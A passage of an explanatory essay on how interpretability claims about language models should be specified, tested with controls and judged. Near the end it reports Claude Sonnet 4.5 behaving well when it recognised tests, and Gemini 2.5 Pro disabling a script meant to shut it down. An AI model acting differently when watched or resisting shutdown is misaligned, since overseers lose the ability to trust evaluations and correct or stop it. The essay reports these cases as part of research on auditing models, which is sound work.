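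Probes and displacements can also point in very different directions within a single set of coordinates. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that the displacement by which a network represents a feature can be almost perpendicular to the probe that reads it. For example, suppose one feature adds (1, 0) to the activation and another adds (10, −1). The probe (1, 10) gives 1 for the first feature and 10 − 10 = 0 for the second, so it detects the first and ignores the second. But its cosine with the first feature's displacement is only 0.10, while the cosine between the two displacements is 0.995. The example depends on long vectors, because Garg and colleagues also prove that if all displacements and probes have lengths close to 1, each probe must nearly line up with its feature's displacement. A mismatch between probe and displacement could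 partly explain why, in Tigges and colleagues' experiment, a direction taken from a simple probe reversed the model's output much less often than one trained to reverse it.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Researchers can meet every condition in Yao and colleagues' scheme without saying whether the network uses what the probe reads. Joshi and colleagues ask for this kind of information. They want researchers to state the estimand (the exact quantity that would answer the question), the class of interventions the question is about, and the equivalence class (the set of hypotheses that the evidence can't separate).

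To sort estimands they use a scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which puts causal questions on three rungs of a ladder. For sentiment, the questions might be:

- Association: do the activations at layer 20 go together with the sentiment of the review?
- Intervention: if we add a displacement at layer 20, does the share of "Positive" answers change, on average over many reviews?
- Counterfactual: would the model have called this particular review positive if the activation had been different and everything else the same?

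A probe tests only for association. If a probe predicts sentiment from layer 12 with 92% accuracy, Joshi and colleagues would accept "sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12", but not "the model represents sentiment at layer 12", because the model may never use the information.

An average effect doesn't determine what happens in individual cases. Suppose a model calls 40 of 100 reviews positive before an intervention and 60 after it. The intervention may have made the model more positive, changing 20 negative answers to positive and leaving the rest unchanged. Or it may have reversed all 100 answers, which would also give 60 positives.

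In medicine, this gap between averages and individuals is hard to close, because nobody can both give a drug to a patient and withhold it on the same day. With a network, we can run the same review twice and change one activation the second time. Joshi and colleagues hold that such experiments still usually fall short of a counterfactual, because they lack a model of what should stay fixed. Their argument is more convincing for a question about sentiment than for one about activations. If we hold the weights, the input and any random choices constant, the second run shows exactly what the model would have written with the changed activation at layer 20. We still can't tell what it would have written had it taken the review to be positive, because the new activation may also encode a different genre, and someone has to decide whether the genre should have stayed the same.

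Joshi and colleagues also estimated how often the wording of a claim suggests a higher rung than the evidence supports. They examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found this gap in 53.5% of the claims they could score. Leaving out cases that rested only on conventional phrases, such as "the circuit", lowered the figure to 47%. They stress that this finding is about language and doesn't make the results behind the claims unreliable.

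The figure is rough because language models did most of the classification. When seven models classified the same claims from the same instructions, the share with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%, and all seven agreed on the rung of a claim's wording only about a third of the time. The instructions put the verb "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for other researchers puts "X encodes Y" on the rung for association. The verb needs a definition wherever it appears, because "layer 20 encodes sentiment" would be a fair report of a good probe under the checklist but would overstate the same result by two rungs under the instructions.

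### What the available interactions can settle

Even when a question is on the right rung, the evidence may not determine its answer. Joshi and colleagues call an estimand identifiable if every hypothesis consistent with the evidence gives it the same value. Which hypotheses the evidence can rule out depends on what the researcher can do with the model. The available data may not separate two properties, such as honesty and formality. Joshi and colleagues therefore conclude that a label belongs to a direction together with the examples used to find it, and that a researcher should report both.

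*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example of how new interventions can narrow the options. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1, so the output always equals X. To find the circuit responsible, we set some units to 0 and check whether the rest still give the right output. They do if we keep A, B, or both. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves A and B tied, and no reasonable preference can break the tie because the two are interchangeable.

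If we set A to 1 by hand while X is 0, the real network outputs 1. The claim that only B matters predicts 0, so it is wrong. Setting B to 1 rules out the claim that only A matters in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both units. More data from the first experiment could not have distinguished between these three accounts.

The required precision also depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that knowing a representation up to an affine map is enough for sorting texts into two classes, because such a map preserves what a linear probe can separate. Steering may require knowing which subspace belongs to a concept, but not the individual directions within it. Editing a single fact would require knowing those directions.

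The two proposals mean different things by equivalence. The group G in Yao and colleagues' scheme contains changes that we regard as making no difference. The equivalence class in Joshi and colleagues' scheme contains hypotheses that we can't yet distinguish, even if they differ as much as "this direction is sentiment" and "this direction is genre". A better experiment can shrink this class but not G. The evidence settles a claim if the claim has the same truth value under every hypothesis still in the class. For example, if we know a representation only up to an invertible matrix, we know whether a linear probe can read sentiment from it, but not whether the directions for sentiment and genre are at right angles.

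Each proposal also helps catch errors that could go unnoticed under the other. The cosine between two keys in a released model is a good estimand that anyone can compute exactly. Only Yao and colleagues' second condition gives a reason not to treat it as a fact about the function the model computes. Conversely, the claim "a linear probe separates positive from negative reviews" remains true under every affine map, but it may be true only because all the positive reviews were of comedies.

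To meet both sets of requirements, "layer 20 encodes sentiment" might become: "In the residual stream after layer 20, at the last token, adding the average activation on positive film reviews minus the average on negative ones raises the share of 'Positive' answers from 40% to 60%. This holds for new reviews in which genre is unrelated to sentiment, and under any affine change of coordinates. We have not ruled out that this direction represents the reviewer's mood instead of the verdict, or that other layers would work as well." From the original claim, a reader can't tell what result would have shown it to be false.

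### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scans with methods common at the time. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions because the analysis involved so many tests. If a result counts as significant when chance would produce it 5% of the time, 500 uncorrected tests on pure noise will give about 25 significant results.

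*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and uses networks with random weights in place of the fish. Many popular methods produce plausible explanations for such networks, as they did in the studies of autoencoders and causal abstraction. According to the paper, an explanation of a network is a statistical estimate, which needs a margin of error and a comparison with a system known to lack the supposed mechanism. The paper distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail, shown here with examples about sentiment.

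| Failure | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The best direction changes with the random seed, or passes one test in 500 by luck | More data, margins of error, corrections for many tests |
| Misspecification | The network stores sentiment along a curve, and every straight direction fits badly | A wider class of explanations |
| Non-identifiability | "Sentiment" and "genre" fit equally well | New inputs or interventions, or reporting both |
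| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A probe can read sentiment, and the researcher reports that the model uses it | An intervention, or a weaker claim |

To test a probe, the paper trains the same kind of probe on B copies of the network with random weights. If k of them score at least as well as the probe on the real network, the p-value is

(1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 100 copies, none of which does as well, it is 1/101, or about 0.01.

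To test for sentiment, the paper probed the average activation of each film review at every layer of a trained BERT model. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but never significantly better than probes on the random copies, although results seemed to be improving in later layers. A probe can learn that the word "boring" counts against a film even from a random network. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. In a test on where places are in the world, the final layers of a small Pythia model clearly beat its random copies.

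These results show that most of the information the probe used was available from the words before the layers were trained, not that BERT lacks information about sentiment. A probe's accuracy alone supports the claim that it does better than guessing, but not that it does better than it would on an untrained copy, so the statement should also specify the comparison. The paper also suggests randomly rotating the activations as a control. This would be a good check on a claim about single neurons but useless for a linear probe, which does equally well after any rotation.

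Calling the trouble statistical fits some of these failures better than others. Estimation error shrinks with more data. Non-identifiability does not, as the network with two interchangeable units shows, and the paper itself treats it as the deeper problem. To define it, the paper asks researchers to specify a set of questions about the network with weights μ that say how much each one matters, a class of permitted explanations, and a measure of error D. The total error of an explanation e is

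L(e) = E[D(true answer to q, e's answer to q)],

where E is the average over questions q drawn according to μ. The explanation is identifiable if only one permitted e has the lowest error, apart from differences we have agreed to ignore.

If several explanations answer every question correctly, asking fewer questions can't narrow them to one, because they will all still answer the remaining questions correctly, and other explanations may now do so too. Permitting fewer explanations can leave only one, but its uniqueness is then partly an assumption, and readers should know that. The paper holds that no choice of questions, permitted explanations and error measure is correct for every purpose, but that once a researcher has made the choice, there is an objective answer to which explanation is best. Someone who believes that a network has one true algorithm can also accept this, since they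 still need evidence that singles out that algorithm.

### Whether naming the assumptions changes anything

Yao and colleagues use a dispute about right angles to answer the possible objection that all this only renames assumptions researchers already make.

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) propose that models represent a category with several members as a solid shape with the members at its corners, and that a hierarchy produces right angles. For example, the arrow for "animal" should be perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "mammal". They tested this on the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models with over 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in hierarchies, and report that the results support the theory.

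Right angles require an inner product, and the choice matters, since for any two arrows that don't lie along one line, some inner product makes them perpendicular. Park and colleagues use one in which concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, should be at right angles. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes how to compute it. One takes the list of numbers that stands for each token in the vocabulary, calculates the covariance matrix C of these lists, and measures the length of an arrow λ in the final activations as

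√(λᵀCλ).

If we change the coordinates of the activations and adjust the token lists to keep every score the same, C changes in a way that keeps this length fixed. The angles therefore don't depend on the choice of coordinates, and a claim about them can meet both of Yao and colleagues' conditions. But other inner products also have this advantage. Cain's whitening, for example, uses the variation in the activations instead of in the vocabulary, so arrows that are perpendicular under one inner product may not be under the other.

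In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues accept the mathematics but dispute the conclusion. They argue that the right angles and solid shapes appear almost everywhere in high-dimensional spaces, and they report similar results from a random control. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries typically have a cosine of about 0.016, and whitening can push vectors further apart.

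A simplified case shows how a hierarchy can seem to produce a right angle by itself. Suppose that, after whitening, four animal words have the vectors (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), and that we represent a concept by the average of its words. "Animal" is then (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). The average of the first two words is (½, ½, 0, 0), so the step from "animal" to this group is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼). This step is perpendicular to "animal" because their dot product is zero. The same is true whether the first two words are "dog" and "horse" or "dog" and "trout". Real vocabularies have far more tokens than dimensions, so their vectors can't all be perpendicular, but small groups of them can be nearly so.

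Stating the inner product gave both sides the same claim to test, though it did not resolve the dispute. Without it, one side could have found right angles with one measure of angle while the other found none with a different measure, and both could have been correct. With it, both sides can test whether real hierarchies come closer to right angles than random groups of words do. In Golechha and colleagues' control, the difference was too small to support Park and colleagues' conclusion. The dispute also shows a limit of Yao and colleagues' scheme, since a claim can be fully specified and true in all permitted coordinates, and still be true of nearly anything. Exposing this required a control of the kind that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends.

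### The cost

The other common objection is that full specification takes too much work. Some of the burden is unavoidable. Yao and colleagues admit that some conclusions will become narrower, and that comparing a probe with a displacement, or directions from two places in a network, will require an explicit conversion. Joshi and colleagues expect full specification to take extra effort at the start of a study, but think it can make some later experiments unnecessary by showing which assumption to check when a method fails on new data.

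The documentation can be brief. Yao and colleagues don't require group-theory notation, as long as a reader can recover the choices from the text. Joshi and colleagues' checklist has seven short items, including the quantity measured, the alternatives not ruled out, and the models and tasks to which the claim applies.

Controls take more work, but often less than one might expect. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, shuffling the labels or randomising part of a network requires no retraining, and 20 random copies are enough to reach a p-value just below 0.05. Running 20 copies of a very large model still takes a lot of compute, and with only 20, researchers can detect only clear differences. The paper also exempts exploratory research, which is meant to produce hypotheses to test later.

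## When an ordinary, incomplete description is correct

"It's five o'clock" leaves out the time zone, but two colleagues in one office can plan their afternoon around it because both assume the same zone. On a phone call from London to New York, the same sentence could make the listener five hours late. Claims about representation are similar. A full specification suits a methods section but is too long for most conversation, and "layer 20 encodes sentiment" may be fine to say to someone who knows what the speaker measured.

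### A test for shorthand

A short claim is acceptable if its hearers fill in the same frame of reference as the speaker and draw only inferences that the evidence supports. A writer can check this in three steps:

1. Write out the full claim, including the model, the inputs, the probe or intervention, and the result.
2. Show the short claim to someone from the intended audience. Ask what they think the researchers did, and what else they would now expect of the model.
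3. Compare the first answer with the full claim, and each expectation with the evidence.

If an answer is wrong, the writer adds whatever would have prevented the mistake. A few words are often enough, such as "a linear probe can read" in place of "the model represents".

The inferences need a separate check because people can agree on the frame and still go wrong. Two researchers may both understand that "encodes" refers to a linear probe, yet one may still expect deleting the direction to change the model's answers. Assuming the wrong frame can be harmless if the claim also holds in that frame, so it is safer to leave the frame out when a claim holds in more frames. Someone in Lisbon who assumes that "five o'clock" means Lisbon time will still be punctual for a meeting in London, because the two cities share a time zone. Likewise, a reader who pictures the activations in rotated coordinates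 will draw no false conclusion about what a linear probe can read.

Under this test, the audience affects only whether the short version succeeds, not whether the full claim is true. A practical difficulty is that writers can't choose their readers. Titles and abstracts are the parts most often read without the details, so they need the most care.

### "The model represents where places are"

A well-known example comes from Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They collected the names of 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places around the world, keeping only those whose English Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. They ran each name through Meta's Llama 2 models and recorded the residual stream at the name's last token. If A is the table of activations, with one row per place, and Y is the table of true latitudes and longitudes,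 the probe is the matrix W that minimises

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the squared error of the predictions, and the second penalizes large weights. Gurnee and Tegmark then tested the probe on places that were not in its training data. They report R², the share of the variation in the true coordinates that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the average location scores about 0. They repeated the test with places in the United States and in New York City, and with a nonlinear probe that had 256 hidden units.

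| Places | 7 billion weights, linear | 7 billion, nonlinear | 70 billion, linear | 70 billion, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 | 0.897 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| United States | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City | 0.219 | 0.204 | 0.359 | 0.312 |

These scores are for activations 60% of the way through each model. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking the model for the place's coordinates made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores noticeably.

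A probe may predict latitude with a high R² even when the model doesn't represent latitude. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a model might only have a yes-or-no feature for each country. A probe could then give "in France" a weight of 46 and "in Japan" a weight of 36, and so predict a latitude of 46 for everywhere in France. The model would represent only countries, and the probe would have learned their latitudes from the labels.

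To test this, they trained probes with one country left out. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. For the largest model, this share was 7% with the country included and 16% with it left out, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right location. They call this weak evidence that the model has learned more than a list of countries, since it might also have features for larger regions.

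Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested simpler representations on the same places. One kind gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear with, and represents a name by averaging the lists for its words. This reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. The lists contain geographic information because the text they are based on does. For example, names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "organising", and names of western places are closer to the names of American universities. A second kind, which has a fixed list for each Wikipedia article, reached 0.79, compared with about 0.9 for the 7-billion-weight Llama. The comparison favours the article lists in one respect, because the right article has already been chosen for each place, whereas the model has to work out which place a name refers to.

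Barenholtz also calculated the R² from guessing, for every place, the average location of the places in its country. It was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is higher than Llama's score. An R² of 0.88 therefore can't show that a model's activations contain more than the country. Within countries, the correlation between the true latitudes and those predicted from Llama's activations was only 0.35. But when Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear map could predict from the country, a new probe trained on the remainder reached a correlation of 0.55 within countries. This is good evidence that the activations contain some information about location within a country, which the original probe partly missed, probably because getting the country right matters so much more to its score.

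When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of training, predictions from every representation were worse than always guessing the average location. For the Americas, half of Llama's predictions were off by more than 150 degrees of longitude. If the representations had directions for latitude and longitude that worked across the whole globe, the predictions for a new continent should have been more accurate. Barenholtz did not test larger models, which might do better.

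None of these results shows whether the model uses the information. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons whose weights lined up with the probe and set them to zero one at a time. When they did this to one such neuron, "Europe" was the next word in five of the ten passages where the model's predictions worsened most. They consider the existence of these neurons very strong evidence that the model uses the information. The experiment suggests that the neuron helps with words about geography, but a neuron that simply meant "in Europe" would have produced a similar result.

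In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, use the location information in their activations. They edited the activations for city names so that a probe's reading moved closer to the city's true location or further from it. The models got better at predicting words such as the city's country when the reading moved closer, and worse when it moved away. The edited activations therefore affect geographical answers in those models, but this doesn't show that the models use coordinates, because an edit that moves the reading towards Paris may work by strengthening the information that the city is in France.

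With its frame stated, the claim about the smaller Llama model becomes: "After layer 19 of 32, at the last token of a place's name, a linear probe accounts for 88% of the variation in latitude and longitude among places it was not trained on. The places come from English Wikipedia, and most are in countries included in the probe's training data. Predicting the coordinates from the country alone would score higher, and fixed word associations provide much of the same information. We have not tested whether the model uses these coordinates to answer questions."

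| Inference from "the model represents where places are" | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|
| A linear probe can estimate the location of a new place on a list like this one | Yes |
| A larger Llama 2 model gives somewhat better estimates | Yes |
| The activations contain more than the country | Yes, but the extra detail is coarse |
| The probe would work on a continent it had never seen | No, it failed this test |
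| The probe would find a street corner in New York | No, the scores there were low |
| The model learned something beyond which words go together | Not by itself, since fixed word associations give much of the same result |
| The model looks places up on an internal map to answer questions | No, and the experiments do not test this |

The short claim is usually fine among people who use probes. They assume that it rests on a linear probe, and they know that a probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, as Gurnee and Tegmark themselves warn. Other readers are more likely to be misled. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) introduces interpretability to philosophers, and a footnote lists "longitude and latitude features" in Llama 2 among its examples. The footnote mentions linear probes, which is enough for a specialist. But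 the main text describes features as distinctions that a model learns because they help it predict the next token. A reader who combines the two will conclude that Llama uses longitude to predict text, which nobody had shown.

Similar wording can also refer to different experiments. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, report that models encode geographic information. They subtracted an embedding model's outputs for places at opposite extremes and ranked other places by their cosine with the difference, without training a probe or using internal activations. This gives an order, such as north to south, but not a position. The "spatial world models" in Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, concern the positions of objects in invented scenes.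 Someone who reads only that "language models represent space" can't tell which of these findings is meant.

### A statement for a regulator

Shorthand is hard to use with a regulator, because the people who file a report may never speak to the people who rely on it. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file documentation describing the system's general logic. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts using the same tool on the same model would file the same description.

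The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was to complete sentences like the earlier one about Ana, Ben and the knife. The tool searches the model's 32,491 internal connections for a circuit that accounts for the behaviour. Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make, taking every option from published software. The last column shows how often two analysts would still disagree if they made that one choice the same way.

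| Choice | Options | Disagreement that remains |
|---|---|---|
| How to score a circuit | 4 | 59% |
| What to substitute for the signal on a deleted connection | 7 | 70% |
| Which objective guides the search | 7 (one failed to run) | 70% |
| How high a circuit must score, which also affects its size | 3 | 71% |
| Which altered sentences supply the substitute signal | 4 | 71% |
| Which version of the test sentences to use | 2 | 72% |
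| Which random sample of sentences to use | 5 | 73% |

Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit that scored high enough. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about where the behaviour mainly takes place (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it involves. This produced nine different statements. The most common, "early layers, many components", came from 41.1% of the combinations, and "late layers, few components" came from 28.5%.

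The chance that two randomly chosen combinations give the same statement is close to the sum of the squared shares, 0.411² + 0.285² + … ≈ 0.27, so they disagree about 73% of the time. Mahale proposes that a statement is fit to file only if at least 80% of defensible analyses agree on it, or 95% under a stricter rule. None of the statements met either threshold. Even the vaguest version, which had two possible wordings, reached only 73% agreement.

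The circuits differed as much as the statements did. In a typical pair, the two circuits shared only 4% of the connections found in either. They also agreed on which sentences they completed correctly hardly more often than chance would predict, so they were not just different routes to the same result. Earlier work had found many valid circuits in tiny networks, and Mahale's results show how having many valid circuits can affect a document that someone else relies on.

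The 73% figure exaggerates the conflict. Circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000, and Mahale's counts imply that roughly two-thirds of the "early layers, many components" statements came from the largest size. The two most common statements could both be true of their own circuits, although Mahale says they contradict each other. A small set of the most important connections could lie mostly in late layers while a much larger set lies mostly in early ones. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and dropped size from the statement, disagreement fell to 27%. Random circuits under the same conditions disagreed 38% of the time, so the method does better than chance but isn't reliable enough for an audit.

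The percentages also depend on the counting method. Each combination had equal weight, and one of the four scoring methods supplied over half of the circuits because it rejected almost none. Mahale tested one small model on one task, and no regulator received a statement.

Even so, the shorthand fails here, unlike in the claim about places. A regulator who reads "the behaviour depends mainly on the early layers" cannot tell what the seven choices were. The regulator would naturally assume that any competent analyst would have found the same thing, and that a second audit would confirm it. The evidence contradicts both assumptions. With the probe for places, a reader who wrongly imagines a nonlinear probe, or a layer slightly later than the one tested, will still expect nearly the right score. Mahale's remedy is for the filing to list the defensible choices and report what share of them support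 the statement. The regulator then doesn't have to decide which choices are best, though someone still has to decide which are defensible.

### Judging a description by what it lets people do

We can also judge a description by what it helps someone achieve, regardless of whether it is complete. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up trying to reverse engineer networks completely. They now start from a goal that matters for safety, which they call a North Star. They then choose a measurable problem on today's models, called a proxy task, that should show progress towards that goal. They try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model.

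Their main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Researchers found a vector associated with this awareness, and when they subtracted it from the activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. On the pragmatic view, "this vector represents awareness of being tested" is a good description because the researchers used the vector to fix a broken test. They didn't have to show that it was the only such direction or that it had no other content.

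The team also apply this standard to their own research. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately a small number of active features could reconstruct an activation. They now say they could not tell what a somewhat lower error meant. They learned more from concrete tasks. For instance, they had predicted that a probe built from a few of these features would work better on unfamiliar data, and this turned out to be mostly false. They still consider autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

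A description can pass this kind of test without any mathematics. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, it could be described as wanting to stay on or as confused by instructions to finish its task and to allow the shutdown. The DeepMind team read its written reasoning, which suggested confusion, and then told it plainly that shutdown took priority. It complied every time, so of the two descriptions, only "confused" predicted its behavior, at least in that setting.

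Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task indicates when a method will work more widely only if it rules out other explanations under which the method would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that disappear when someone rephrases the question, and steering vectors that have the wrong strength on new kinds of input. In the audit of Claude, subtracting the vector might have removed the model's suspicion and revealed how it behaves in ordinary use. It might instead have damaged the model's restraint and caused bad behaviour that users would never see. Both explanations fit the rise in bad behaviour from 0% to 8%, but 8% is a useful estimate for ordinary use only if the first is correct. Subtracting other vectors of the same length would help distinguish the two explanations, since a rise of the same size would point to general damage.

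The DeepMind team acknowledge that a method can do well on a proxy and still miss the goal. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss strategic deception. They propose to keep testing on new data and to change the proxy when it stops tracking the goal. Joshi and colleagues want to know beforehand which assumption would have to fail for the method to stop working. They accept that practical success may be enough for exploratory research, so the disagreement matters most when a failure would be serious and the method is first tested on new data in real use.

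### Approximate, relative and merely useful

People often defend an imperfect description by saying that it is roughly right, that it is a matter of perspective, or that it works. These are different claims, and evidence for one doesn't support the others.

An approximate description is close to a value that exists independently of the description. In Barenholtz's tests, half of Llama's predictions were within 758 km of the true location. That is close enough to tell Spain from Poland, but not Madrid from Barcelona. We can state the error, and a better probe might reduce it.

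A relative description can be exact, but it needs a frame. Suppose a probe places Samoa at 178° east, when its true longitude is 172° west. If longitudes run from −180 to 180, as on most maps, the error is 350 degrees. If they run from 0 to 360, it is 10 degrees. Both errors are exact, and more data would not bring them together, but anyone who knows the two conventions can convert between them. The choice still matters because, as Chen and colleagues point out, ordinary training penalises a probe for the larger error even though the two points are close on the globe. They therefore also trained probes on distance over the earth's surface.

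A description can be justified by its usefulness alone, even if it is neither close to the truth nor exact in any frame. "This vector is the model's awareness of being tested" helped auditors find behaviour that they would have missed. The description would have been just as helpful if the vector mainly tracked artificial-sounding prompts, provided that subtracting the vector had the same effect. Auditors would need to check whether the description is still useful for another model or audit. Describing the vector as "approximately" awareness of being tested is a stronger claim. To justify it, someone would have to define that awareness in terms of activations and measure how far the vector is from it.
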